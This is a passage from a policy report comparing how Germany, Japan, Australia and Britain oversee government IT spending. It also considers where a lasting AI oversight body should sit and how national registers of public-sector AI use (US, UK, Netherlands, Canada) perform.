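Merz's government could have created a central digital budget, which would have been a stronger tool. The advisory board for the previous government's digital strategy had asked for one, according to Birkenmaier and colleagues at the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The government instead left the money with the ministries and gave the new digital ministry a say over how they spend it.

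The decree exempts the whole defence ministry and its agencies, security and police work under the interior ministry, the foreign intelligence service and the tax administration. The defence exemption puts the fastest-growing part of federal digital spending outside the veto. *Der Digitalhaushalt 2026* (Bertschek, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that federal digital spending will rise from €20.4 billion in 2025 to €24.2 billion in 2026. The armed forces account for about €3 billion of the increase and are the largest category of digital spending for the first time. Without them, digital spending in the core budget would be flat.

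The boundaries are also unclear in places. Some agencies under the interior ministry do both security and civilian work, so Birkenmaier and colleagues had to decide case by case how to classify them. The requirement doesn't cover legally independent federal bodies either, such as the Federal Employment Agency, which pays unemployment benefit. When Green MPs asked whether the government would extend it to them, the government answered only that the ministry was keeping to the decree (Bundesregierung, written reply, *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, 2026).

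Exemptions like these would exclude many of the most important systems from an AI body's oversight, since police forces, tax offices and benefit agencies all have reasons to use AI to decide whom to investigate.

### How a German project gets consent

A project needs consent if it costs at least €500,000 in one year or €3 million in total. A project of any cost also needs consent if it serves one of several strategic purposes, including cybersecurity, shared federal IT and the introduction of modern digital technology "of considerable scope". The last purpose could cover a cheap AI system with wide effects, though someone has to decide that the effects are wide enough.

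BMDS's *Überblick Zustimmungsvorbehalt für alle wesentlichen IT-Ausgaben der unmittelbaren Bundesverwaltung* (2025), slides that the digital ministry prepared for other ministries, explains the consent procedure. Ministries enter their IT projects in an online planning tool at least 28 days before their budget estimates are due. The digital ministry selects the essential ones and can consent, consent with conditions or refuse. The finance ministry then leaves refused projects out of the budget. For 2027 the digital ministry made AI the main focus of its checks, alongside areas such as cloud services and data centres.

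Tying the veto to the budget is a good idea in principle, because it avoids the late requests that troubled GDS. A German ministry must pass the check before it gets any money, and it has little reason to hide a project, since the finance ministry won't fund one that the digital ministry hasn't seen.

Germany's rules became weaker between the agreement and the first budget. The Chancellery, the digital ministry and the finance ministry signed the agreement on 27 November 2025. As the slides quote it, a ministry had to confirm in writing that it had the digital ministry's consent. *Verwaltungsdigitalisierung* (2026), a report by the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, to parliament's budget committee, describes the instructions the finance ministry sent out in January 2026 for drawing up the 2027 budget. Under those instructions a ministry no longer had to confirm consent, only that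 it had submitted the project in time, that the digital ministry had not refused it, and that it would observe any conditions.

### What the first round produced

Ministries had until 22 April 2026 to submit projects, and the digital ministry had until 20 May to object. Ministries submitted more than 3,400 projects with a combined budget of about €7.1 billion, a total the auditors describe as methodologically uncertain. Of these projects, 3,081 needed consent. According to provisional figures from early June, the digital ministry approved 2,905 without conditions, approved 157 with conditions or comments, and refused 19.

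The ministry did not examine all 3,081 projects. Checking them all in 28 days would have meant about 110 a day, weekends included, which is many times what GDS handled in 2025. Projects that the ministry didn't reach in time received consent automatically, and it could not tell the auditors how many of the 2,905 had passed this way. The ministry was also still being set up. It had 109 vacant posts on 30 April, eight days into the review period, and its own IT had been running normally only since late March.

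The government's reply to the Green MPs gives an idea of what the ministry might have found with more time. By the end of March, the ministry had looked at just over 200 projects and had given comments or conditions on more than 50 of them, about a quarter. In the full round, it commented on or refused fewer than 6%. At the earlier rate, it would have responded to more than 750 projects, rather than 176. That estimate is probably too high, because the ministry may well have started with the projects that worried it most, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many projects with faults went through unread.

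The ministry seems to have focused on larger projects. The 157 that received conditions or comments had a combined budget of about €920 million, or nearly €6 million each, compared with an average of about €2 million for all submitted projects.

The digital ministry told the auditors that it had never planned to check everything within 28 days. It had deliberately defined essential spending broadly to get an overview of federal IT, and had chosen a few topics to examine closely. The auditors thought it should have used a narrower definition and checked everything the definition covered. Birkenmaier and colleagues had recommended a broad definition a year earlier. Using 2024 budget figures, they estimated that the requirement would cover about €12 billion under the widest definition and about €3 billion under one limited to large projects in core IT. They too warned that an overly broad definition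 would burden the administration.

The ministry needs to be told about many projects, because it can't spot duplicates among systems it doesn't know about, but it can examine only a small share of them well. The mistake was to use one threshold for both notification and review, and to treat silence as consent. An AI body could avoid this by asking departments to register every system but requiring explicit approval before any high-impact system goes live.

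### Conditions that nobody has to meet

A ministry that gets consent with conditions is supposed to follow them. The auditors found no rule on how the digital ministry should check this, or on what happens if a ministry ignores a condition. They expected the money for these projects to appear in the 2027 budget without any block on it, so ministries could spend it as they liked. The digital ministry could look at a multi-year project again in the next budget round, but by then the ministry running it may have signed contracts, and the auditors doubted that anyone would refuse it.

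The digital ministry plans to follow up on its conditions in regular talks with the other ministries. The auditors pointed out that these talks are not binding. British rules were stricter on paper because they tied conditions to the next approval.

The two sides also disagree about what the digital ministry may do once the budget is settled. The ministry says it can still impose conditions on a project or refuse it, even if work is already under way, because the agreement covers the time before, during and after the drafting of the budget. The auditors couldn't find such a power in the agreement. They argued that ministries should be able to rely on money they have been granted, and that a 28-day deadline would be pointless if the digital ministry could object at any time. Their reading seems more natural. If it is right, consent by silence is final, and Germany has no central power to stop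 a running project.

The ministry's information was poor as well. It announced its criteria only in March 2026, and the planning tool didn't ask whether projects met them, though ministries could add this in a free-text box. One priority topic was low-code software, which lets staff build simple applications with little programming. The ministry would normally approve low-code projects only on one of two platforms, but it often couldn't tell from the entries which platform a project used. Where information was missing, it tended to consent with conditions rather than hold up the project. Some of the 157 conditional approvals may therefore reflect a badly designed form more than faults in the projects.

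The government also hadn't finished writing the standards that the veto was meant to enforce. Germany is building a set of shared components and technical rules called the Deutschland-Stack, due in 2028, and in July 2026 many of its standards were still undecided. The ministry hadn't finished checking whether its two approved low-code platforms met the standards that did exist.

The government is more positive. In May 2026 it called the consent requirement an effective veto that applied in every phase of the budget process. Deutscher Bundestag's *Bundesregierung setzt auf zentrale IT-Steuerung* (2026) reports that the government said in November that the digital ministry had used the requirement extensively since work on the 2027 budget began. The auditors accept that the requirement is new and seems suitable in principle. The digital ministry plans to let ministries rate their own projects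 against its criteria and to use AI to speed up its checks. The government wants the requirement to produce measurable savings by late 2027. The digital ministry will evaluate it in 2028, though an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

Opposition politicians have also criticised the ministry for controlling too little money. *Strukturelle Defizite des Bundesministeriums für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Naujok, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions from the AfD party, quotes press reports that the ministry controls about 11% of federal digital spending. More recent figures from Bertschek and colleagues show it managing about €4.5 billion, nearly a fifth of the total, though about two-thirds of that comes from a temporary fund. The share matters less than it appears to, because the consent requirement is meant to influence money that other ministries hold, but it leaves the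 digital ministry with little money of its own to offer ministries that cooperate.

### Japan: holding other ministries' IT money

Japan went further than Germany by moving the budget for the national government's information systems to its Digital Agency, which opened in September 2021 under a law that parliament passed that year. The prime minister formally heads the agency, and a digital minister runs it. It makes a single budget request for these systems, then passes the money on to the ministries that run them. The agency builds some systems itself and others jointly with a ministry. The ministries keep the rest but still depend on the agency for the money.

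Japan's Digital Agency reviews a project before the budget request, while the budget is being drawn up, and before the ministry spends the money. It can therefore hold back funds from a ministry that wants its own data centre when a shared cloud would do. The digital minister can also make formal recommendations to other ministers, who have a legal duty to respect them. That duty is weaker than a duty to obey, but it matters more when the minister making the recommendation also controls the IT budget.

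The main advantage over the German system is that a ministry gets no money unless the Digital Agency acts, so it has good reason to supply the information the agency needs. In Germany, a project goes ahead even if the overseeing ministry does nothing, and a ministry that writes a vague entry in the planning tool faces little consequence. Pooled budgets also exist on a smaller scale within Germany. Birkenmaier and colleagues mention that the states of Hesse and Brandenburg have set up their own digital budgets.

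The law excludes systems that concern national security. A pooled budget also has a weakness that a veto doesn't, because it makes the agency partly responsible for systems it doesn't run. If a ministry's pension system fails, the ministry can blame the agency for cutting its funds, and the agency can blame the ministry for running the system badly. British reformers complained about a milder form of this blurred responsibility.

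Pooling also directs attention to cost. The government aimed to cut the running costs of its systems by 30% between the 2020 and 2025 fiscal years, but lower costs don't show whether a system treats people fairly. A budget holder would also find it hard to spot AI added as a new feature to software a ministry already pays for, since there would be no new request to examine.

### Australia: a check before ministers decide

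Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), whose role has changed several times since 2015, gets its influence from its place in the Cabinet's budget process. An agency that wants new money for a digital project has to take its proposal through the DTA, which checks whether it is well planned, follows government digital policy and uses what other agencies already have. Ministers see the DTA's advice when they decide whether to fund the project.

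Ministers approve the largest and riskiest projects in two steps. They first approve an outline and release enough money to prepare a detailed business case. They release the money to build the system only after they have seen that case. An agency that discovers a serious problem during planning can change course before it has signed a large contract, and the centre can review the project again with much more information than it had at the start.

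The DTA's oversight continues after funding. Its framework covers six stages: planning, prioritising, testing proposals, assurance during delivery, buying, and running the finished system. It tracks major projects, reports on how likely each is to deliver its promised results, and can alert ministers when one is in trouble. The powers in the other three countries don't cover the later stages of a project as clearly. Continued oversight would also suit AI systems, which can change after approval.

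Ministers make the final decision, though, and the framework rests on budget rules and government policy rather than its own law. This makes it less heavy-handed than the British control, since no central official refuses a department's project outright. But the DTA's influence depends on whether ministers listen to it, so a department with a powerful minister can probably get a weak proposal through.

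The check also applies mostly when agencies ask for new money, so an agency that can pay for a system from its existing budget may never have to put a proposal to Cabinet. Legally separate bodies, such as government-owned companies, are largely exempt from the rules too.

### The five powers compared

The table compares the four countries' powers with the British control as it stood just before the government abolished it. The French column covers the binding opinion but not the compulsory tools, which have no track record yet.

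| | United Kingdom, to April 2026 | France | Germany | Japan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public-facing services over £100,000, other digital spending over £1 million | Projects over €9 million | €500,000 a year, €3 million in total, or a strategic purpose | Any request for IT money within the pooled budget | Request to Cabinet for new digital funding |
| Legal basis | Government spending rules | Decree of October 2019 | Chancellor's decree of May 2025 and an agreement between ministries | Law of 2021 | Budget rules and government policy |
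| Time limit | 28 days, with pauses for questions | About a month | 28 days, after which silence counts as consent | Follows the yearly budget | Follows the budget timetable |
| Exemptions | Bodies outside central government | Classified systems | Defence, police and security, foreign intelligence, tax administration, legally separate bodies | National security systems | Mostly legally separate bodies |
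| Main weakness | Many small cases, and little effect on duplication | Comes before the start, so it misses later failures | Many projects passed unexamined, and no rule enforces conditions | Blurs responsibility between the agency and the ministry that runs the system | Misses systems that agencies pay for from existing budgets |

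## Where to place the body so that it outlasts a change of government

Germany's digital ministry and its veto rest on a chancellor's decree, so a later chancellor could undo them by issuing another. Few central digital units have a stronger legal basis. A government that wants a lasting oversight body for AI has roughly four options: place it in the office of the president or prime minister, in the finance ministry, or in a line ministry (an ordinary department with its own policy area), or create it by law as an independent body. Governments have used the first three options for digital units, but hardly ever the fourth.

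### GDS after its first minister

GDS began in the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and for four years Francis Maude could overrule departments that objected to it. GDS's first director, Mike Bracken, told other governments that digital leaders need "proximity to political power", in a debate reported by Ross (2018) in *The rise and fall of GDS*. He also said that departments resisted shared platforms because their leaders measured power by how much they controlled. GDS's best-known early partner was the driving licence agency in Swansea, which cut its running costs by 19% in two years while moving services online. Bracken credited this partly to a helpful permanent secretary and partly to the agency's distance from London, which meant "nobody was looking". Even with a strong minister, GDS did some of its best work where an agency wanted its help.

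Maude and Bracken both left their posts in 2015. GDS kept its spending control, its platforms and its place in the Cabinet Office, but the largest departments soon began to reassert their authority over it, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, a university research centre. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital Government* (July 2019) dates the loss of momentum to Maude's departure, according to a summary by UKAuthority, a news site about public sector technology. The MPs found that political leadership had been lacking and that GDS had an unclear role and too little authority to change other departments. They asked the government to decide whether GDS needed powers to compel departments.

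Global Government Forum's *UK's digital strategy has lost momentum, say MPs* adds that Britain fell from first to fourth in a United Nations ranking of online government between 2016 and 2018. That is weak evidence, since a country can slip because others improve. The MPs' explanation is more convincing because GDS's formal powers had changed so little. In 2019 it could still refuse spending but no longer had a minister keen to use that power.

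Ministers then began to divide GDS's work. In spring 2018 they moved data policy to the culture department, and digital identity policy followed a few months later. The think tank Policy Exchange wanted GDS to move there too, arguing that splitting digital work between two departments blurred accountability and slowed everything down, as ITPro's *Give DCMS responsibility for GDS, urges think tank* reports. Instead, the government split GDS itself in 2021, separating the people who wrote the standards from those who built the platforms. A new Central Digital and Data Office took over strategy, standards and staff skills, while GDS concentrated on building products, according to the UK government.

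The post meant to coordinate this work had a permanent holder for about two of its six years. *Government scraps cross-department chief digital officer role* (Trendall, 2025) reports that the government announced a single digital chief for all departments in 2019, failed twice to recruit one, and in 2021 gave many of the duties to Joanna Davinson as head of the new strategy office. Mike Potter became the first government chief digital officer in 2022 and left in September 2024. Davinson came out of retirement to cover for nine months, and in December 2025 a minister told MPs that nobody would replace her. The permanent secretary of the science and technology department took on the work instead.

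### The move to a line ministry

In July 2024, days after winning the general election, Labour moved GDS, the strategy office and the Incubator for AI to the science and technology department. The incubator, a small team set up in 2023, built AI tools for officials. In January 2025, the government merged all three with a geospatial data team and the unit that advised on responsible use of technology. According to Government Digital Service's *Same name, new ambitions* (2025), GDS considered many names for the merged body and kept the old one because of its reputation.

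Trendall (2024), in *'On reflection I feel more optimistic'*, asked outside experts about the move. Joe Hill of the think tank Reform thought the Cabinet Office had too many responsibilities to do them all well, which made being based there less valuable. Heather Cover-Kus of the industry association techUK worried that GDS would deal with the big departments as an equal rather than from the centre. She was most concerned about the incubator, whose influence had come from the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Gavin Freeguard of the Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was close to the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, and asked what would happen after a reshuffle. Kyle had left the job by the autumn of 2025.

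The line ministry did bring benefits. In Civil Service World's *'Not just a policy department'*, the ministry's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, points to £1.2 billion for shared digital priorities and four years of settled funding, which is unusual in government. Christine Bellamy, who had run GDS, says it could never have delivered the digital driving licence alone because it lacked the policy staff. Both were defending a merger they led, but the driving licence is a good example, since changing what counts as a legal document takes policy work as well as software.

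The arrangement was weaker on authority. MPs on the Committee of Public Accounts doubted that the department could make others change how they bought technology, according to Computer Weekly. The prime minister seems to have had a similar doubt. Soon after announcing a national digital ID in September 2025, Starmer put the Cabinet Office in charge of the programme and left GDS to design and build it, as Computer Weekly's *Cabinet Office pinches digital ID responsibility from GDS* reports. This returned the programme he cared about most to the centre, fifteen months after the government had moved digital work out of it.

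### What the move cost

The transfer of 1,226 staff took about a year and finished in the summer of 2025. Mian told Civil Service World that it had not gone "100% smoothly". The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was harsher in June 2026. Its report *Rewiring the state* concluded that delays caused by the move, together with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's digital plan (main passages quoted in Trendall, 2026, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*). The MPs thought the Cabinet Office should have housed the digital centre, because every department now depends on digital technology. They still advised against moving it back, since another reorganisation so late in the parliament would be unrealistic.

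Officials' own deadlines suggest a typical delay of six months or more. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a website's summary of a letter to the Committee of Public Accounts, lists what happened to the department's promises about AI in government. A method for measuring the cost of outdated systems and a way to track the money for replacing them both slipped from January 2026 to the autumn. Better routes for buying AI slipped from January to September, and guidance on reporting digital and AI performance slipped from June to December.

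Reorganisation explains only part of this. Mian mentioned changes to "organisational structures", but he blamed the delay in costing outdated systems on the time it took to find staff. The merger probably made that harder, though nobody can say by how much. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, Dunlop puts the cost of restructuring departments at up to hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, aligned salaries and lost productivity. That estimate is for reorganisations in general, and the government has not published one for this move.

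On 14 July 2026 Mian (2026) wrote to MPs again, setting out eight programmes to improve digital and AI skills over the following year. He would oversee progress by chairing a committee of departmental technology chiefs and through half-yearly reviews with other permanent secretaries. A week later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Mian's department.

### The break-up of July 2026

Burnham split the department's work three ways. Science and innovation went to the business department and GDS to the culture department. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangers. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet with a new AI Taskforce inside it. On 21 July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) treated GDS's future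 home as undecided. The government settled that the next day, but two weeks later Chi Onwurah, who chaired the MPs' committee, was still asking ministers to confirm where individual teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026).

Even the official announcements differ on where the AI Security Institute sits. The government's fact sheet places it in the Cabinet Office, while the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) places it in the new prime ministerial office. The taskforce reports to both the cabinet secretary, who is the most senior civil servant, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports to the prime minister.

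Dunlop points out that GDS now includes the Incubator for AI, so the team that builds AI tools for officials is in the culture department, while the Cabinet Office leads on getting officials to use them. Policy Exchange wanted the culture department to hold all digital work, but the 2026 arrangement gives it GDS without the AI half. A member of the House of Lords argues in Computer Weekly's *The departmental deckchairs have been shuffled* that GDS had authority because it was close enough to the centre to impose standards departments would otherwise ignore. Dunlop is less sure that being at the centre helps, since GDS also struggled to transform departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

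They are probably both right, but about different periods. GDS was powerful in the Cabinet Office when a minister there used his own authority to support it, and much less so afterwards.

The Computer Weekly article also quotes Laura Gilbert, who used to run the incubator, as saying that the announcement came the same week that staff affected by the previous reorganisation finally got their new laptops.

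Burnham also scrapped the digital ID scheme in his first week (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). Starmer had moved the scheme to the centre of government to protect it, but this also tied it to him, and it barely outlasted him. The less political products of the Government Digital Service (GDS) carried on. In November 2026 GDS was still promoting its digital Veteran Card, which had passed 23,000 downloads.

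### The United States, Australia, Canada and Argentina

The US Digital Service had the most powerful location of any unit, inside the Executive Office of the President, but no law had created it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed an order that renamed it the United States DOGE Service and made it part of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk championed. The order also required agency heads to give the unit full and prompt access to their unclassified records and IT systems. In February the administration dismissed about 40 of the original staff, and another 21 resigned in protest.

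A new government could repurpose an AI body instead of abolishing it. Trump kept the unit because it already had a budget, technical staff and working relationships across government that he could use for a new purpose. An AI body would hold a list of sensitive systems and might have the right to inspect them, so the law that creates it should state what it may use that access for.

18F sat lower down, in the General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, but its distance from the president didn't protect it. On 1 March 2025 the agency's managers emailed the whole team that they considered 18F's work non-critical and were closing it. Login.gov, the shared sign-in that 18F had helped to build, kept running.

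Australia's digital unit survived by switching from building services to overseeing projects. Malcolm Turnbull, then the communications minister, set up the Digital Transformation Office in 2015 to build better services, on the British model, and took it with him when he became prime minister that September. A year later his government renamed it the Digital Transformation Agency and told it to oversee large projects. Its founding head, Paul Shetler, left within weeks. In 2021 the government moved most of the agency's remaining building work elsewhere, and the agency retired the design system it had made for government websites. Labor won the 2022 election and moved the agency into the finance portfolio, where it continued to advise ministers on funding requests for digital projects. This role was probably easier to keep than a prime minister's flagship project, because every government has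 to write a budget. But the agency lost most of the engineers who could have judged a project from experience.

The Canadian Digital Service started in 2017 with three years of funding. It was part of the Treasury Board Secretariat, which manages federal spending and sets rules for departments. In 2023 the government moved it to the employment and social development department, which runs benefits and public service counters. Its messaging tool, GC Notify, moved with it. The tool is adapted from GDS's Notify, which has also survived reorganisation in Britain. The Treasury Board kept the power to make rules, including those for automated decisions. The service had never had powers of its own, so it lost little authority in the move, but it no longer shared a department with the people who made the rules.

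In the 2018 debate, Bracken called Argentina the most impressive country at introducing platforms quickly, and credited this to its digital team's access to the centre of government. President Mauricio Macri had given the work its own ministry in 2015. Two months after the debate, Macri cut the number of ministries to save money and reduced the digital team's ministry to a secretariat. He lost the presidency in 2019. The next government reorganised the team again but kept Mi Argentina, the app for citizens' documents, and later used it for Covid vaccination certificates.

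### What survives

| Change | What lasted | What went |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2015: Maude leaves | Spending control, GOV.UK, seat in the Cabinet Office | Strong ministerial backing, several senior staff |
| Britain, 2024: move to the science department | GDS's name and platforms | Chief digital officer post, seat at the centre |
| Britain, 2026: break-up of that department | Digital Veteran Card and other GDS products | Digital ID scheme, a single department for digital and AI |
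| United States, 2025: Trump's return | Login.gov, laws on websites and AI lists | 18F, the US Digital Service's original mission |
| Australia, 2016 to 2022 | Oversight of large projects | Most in-house building, shared design system |
| Canada, 2023: move to a benefits department | GC Notify, Treasury Board rules | Place beside the rule-makers |
| Argentina, 2018 to 2019 | Mi Argentina | Modernisation ministry |

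Platforms that people use every day have lasted best, because switching them off would cause immediate trouble. An oversight body lacks this protection. If it stopped reviewing AI systems, most people wouldn't notice until something went wrong, and a new minister might see ending the reviews mainly as a saving.

Budgets and posts give a body less protection. In June 2026 GDS was due an extra £117.2 million for the year (Horton, 2026, *DSIT spending plans put digital government and AI at heart of reform*), but its department ceased to exist within weeks. The Treasury normally moves a budget along with the staff, so GDS may well keep the money for now. At the next spending round, the culture secretary will have to argue for its funding alongside that of museums and sport.

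Law is the strongest protection that an oversight body can realistically get. Trump first ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI in December 2020. Congress made that duty law two years later, and it has survived two changes of president. Congress also required agencies to follow common website standards in 2018, and those standards outlasted the 18F team that helped write them. The best example of a whole unit that rests on law is Uruguay's digital agency, AGESIC, which sits in the president's office under a 2005 statute. It has kept its role through two changes of governing party, in 2020 and 2025, and in 2023 parliament also gave it the job of writing the national AI strategy. One country can't prove much, and Uruguay's politics are calmer than most, but AGESIC suggests that a unit in the president's office can keep its role when the president changes.

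Governments don't always obey statutes, though. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. A government can also keep a statutory body in place but leave it without enough staff.

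### Weighing the four seats

Placing a unit in the head of government's office gives it the most influence over departments but makes it most vulnerable to a change of government. That location suits a campaign with an end date, such as getting an emergency service online, but an AI oversight body needs to review systems for as long as departments run them.

A finance ministry is close to permanent because every government needs one, and departments already have to deal with it. It would be a reasonable place for the body if the main risk were waste. But Maude's complaint that finance ministries lose interest once a budget exists would be more serious for AI, because a cheap system can do a lot of harm. Canada and Australia have both placed digital units in or near the parts of government that manage public money, and neither case shows whether a finance ministry would refuse a system that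 was good value but unfair.

A unit in a line ministry can get policy staff and steady money, as GDS did, but it has to persuade departments of the same rank as its own. It can also be caught up in a reorganisation that has little to do with its work. The British science department, for example, lasted just over three years.

An independent body is the hardest to capture or close. The head of Britain's National Audit Office, for example, serves a single ten-year term and is an officer of the House of Commons, and MPs rather than ministers agree the office's budget. The office has been able to criticise both GDS and GDS's critics under different governments. But it mostly examines projects after the money has been spent, and it cannot stop them. If an independent AI body could block a system, ministers would ask why an unelected official may stop a service they promised to voters, and who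 answers to parliament for the delay.

The best compromise is probably to fix the body's powers in law but not its location. A statute could give a named official the duty to keep the register of AI systems and the power to refuse the riskiest, with a fixed term and a published reason for any dismissal. The official's staff could sit in the finance ministry or the Cabinet Office, where they would hear about projects early. If a later prime minister moved the staff, as British prime ministers tend to, the official would keep the duty and the power.

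### Promoting AI and checking it

The July 2026 announcements made the Cabinet Office responsible for spreading AI across the civil service but didn't assign anyone to check it. The central body closest to that role is the AI Security Institute, which concentrates on advanced models rather than on how a benefits office uses them. Narayan leads both the institute and the AI Taskforce, according to Government Transformation's *Monthly recap*, so the minister responsible for increasing the use of AI also oversees the people most likely to find reasons for caution.

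This arrangement can cause trouble even when everyone acts in good faith. A minister can count new users within months, while unfair decisions may take years to come to light. Someone who has promised quick results will tend to treat a doubtful test result as something to fix later. Staff also notice which kind of news their minister welcomes. The United States had the same problem with nuclear power, which the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated. Partly for that reason, Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate regulator.

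The best argument for combining the roles is that a body that helps departments finds out about their systems sooner. When GDS relied on its spending control, it often heard of projects too late to change much. A department that dreads inspection may still welcome help from engineers. The incubator built a transcription tool called Minute, which the justice ministry then adapted for probation officers, halving their note-taking time. People who have watched officers use such a tool know far more about where it goes wrong than a reviewer working from a form. Mian's July letter describes GDS as both helping departments and reviewing their progress twice a year.

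However, offering help gives a body access only to departments that ask for it, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to ask. Helping to build a tool also makes the body a poor judge of it. If the incubator had built a tool that garbled the words of speakers with certain accents, its own staff would have had to report the fault. The science department did close several of the incubator's pilots in 2026, which shows that a builder can give up its own tools. But it closed them because better commercial products had appeared, which is much easier than admitting that a tool has harmed someone.

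The government modelled the AI Taskforce on the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, and its example supports separating the people who buy a technology from those who judge its safety. The Vaccines Taskforce chose and bought Covid vaccines, but the medicines regulator decided whether they were safe enough to use. The regulator still had early access to trial data, which it studied as the results came in instead of waiting for a finished application. Britain approved its first vaccine in December 2020, before any other Western country.

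An AI body could work in a similar way. The helpers would tell the reviewers as soon as they started work on a system, and the reviewers could see the test results as they arrived. The official who could refuse the system would have a separate budget and the right to publish findings, and would not report to the minister for AI adoption. Some departments would be more guarded with the helpers, since anything they admitted might reach a reviewer. That is a real drawback, but a smaller one than letting the people who promised a system decide whether it is safe.

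## Finding the AI in use and deciding which systems need review

An official legally required to keep a register of AI systems may still not know what departments use, because the departments have to fill it in. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada have all built such registers (called AI inventories in the United States) since 2020. An oversight body needs to know about nearly all the systems in use, but it can review a smaller share of them.

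### Four registers

The American inventories are the oldest of the four and the largest. Federal agencies outside the defence department and the intelligence services must send a list of their AI uses every year to OMB, the White House budget office. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), planned, trial, working and recently retired uses all count, and so does AI inside other software or AI that a contractor built. An agency may have to answer 23 questions about each use, including what problem it addresses, who built it, what data went into it and which demographic variables it relies on. High-impact systems in full operation bring nine more, on matters such as testing, independent review and appeals. (High-impact AI is, roughly, AI whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services.)

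OMB keeps the list manageable by letting an agency report each of 20 common office uses once, however many teams use AI for it. These include transcribing meetings, sorting email and writing first drafts. If one of these uses is high-impact, the agency has to list it separately.

The US federal inventories for 2025 list 3,611 uses of AI, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It puts growth over the year at 105%, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts it at 69%. The percentages differ because the first uses a 2024 count of 1,757 and the second a count of about 2,130. Neither measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which is more than a quarter of the increase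 on Brookings' figures. But NASA told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that its use had not changed much and that it was now reporting research projects it had previously left out.

Britain's register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, is smaller because it covers fewer kinds of tools. Public bodies publish a record of what a tool is for, how it works and how it affects decisions. According to the UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the standard is meant for tools that significantly influence a decision with a public effect, or that deal directly with the public, so an assistant that helps officials write memos needs no record.

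The standard dates from 2021, but it was voluntary for more than two years and hardly anyone used it. In February 2024, ministers announced that departments would have to use it. A year later, the Committee of Public Accounts complained that only 33 records had been published by January 2025. The total reached 59 that May, with 53 of those less than a year old, according to Data in Government's blog post *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). By April 2026, there were 125 records. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, reports that departments had met their target of publishing a record for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025. The target excluded tools that nobody had identified and the public bodies attached to departments, which run many of the services people use. Britain's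 2025 review counted more uses of AI in just four departments than there are records in the register, though many of those uses would not need a record.

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, and it had several hundred entries by early 2025. No general law obliges public bodies to use it, but ministries promised to list their most consequential algorithms by the end of 2025, and many councils take part. The register covers algorithms, not only AI, so a simple benefits formula can appear beside a machine-learning model. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, recommends the register's public dashboard as a model for her own government.

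Canada published its register in November 2025, using data the government already held and asking departments to confirm it. The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. They found that 44% of the systems were still in development and nearly a quarter of entries didn't say what data the system used. Few entries explained how staff learn to interpret the output or what they should do when it is wrong. The study examined only the descriptions, so some departments may train their staff well without mentioning it. A second version of the register is due by the end of 2026,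 and officials were drafting it in June, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Federal agencies, except defence and intelligence | Departments and many of their public bodies | Nobody by general law; ministries have promised to | Federal institutions, at the Treasury Board's request |
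| What counts | Nearly all AI, with common office uses grouped | Tools that influence public decisions or deal with the public | Algorithms, including simple ones | AI systems, except low-risk commercial features |
| Entries | 3,611 (2025 inventories) | 125 (April 2026) | Several hundred (early 2025) | 409 (November 2025) |
| Main gap | AI that contractors supply | Public bodies attached to departments | Most systems, when auditors checked in 2024 | Organisations with no entries, and details of data |

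Australia asks agencies for a statement about their use of AI, a lighter duty than providing a list. A year after the statements became compulsory, University of Sydney researchers reported that many were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

### What departments leave out

The Netherlands Court of Audit provided the clearest evidence of how incomplete a register can be. In 2024 it asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these were in the public register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Ministries have probably closed some of the gap since, because their own deadline fell a year later.

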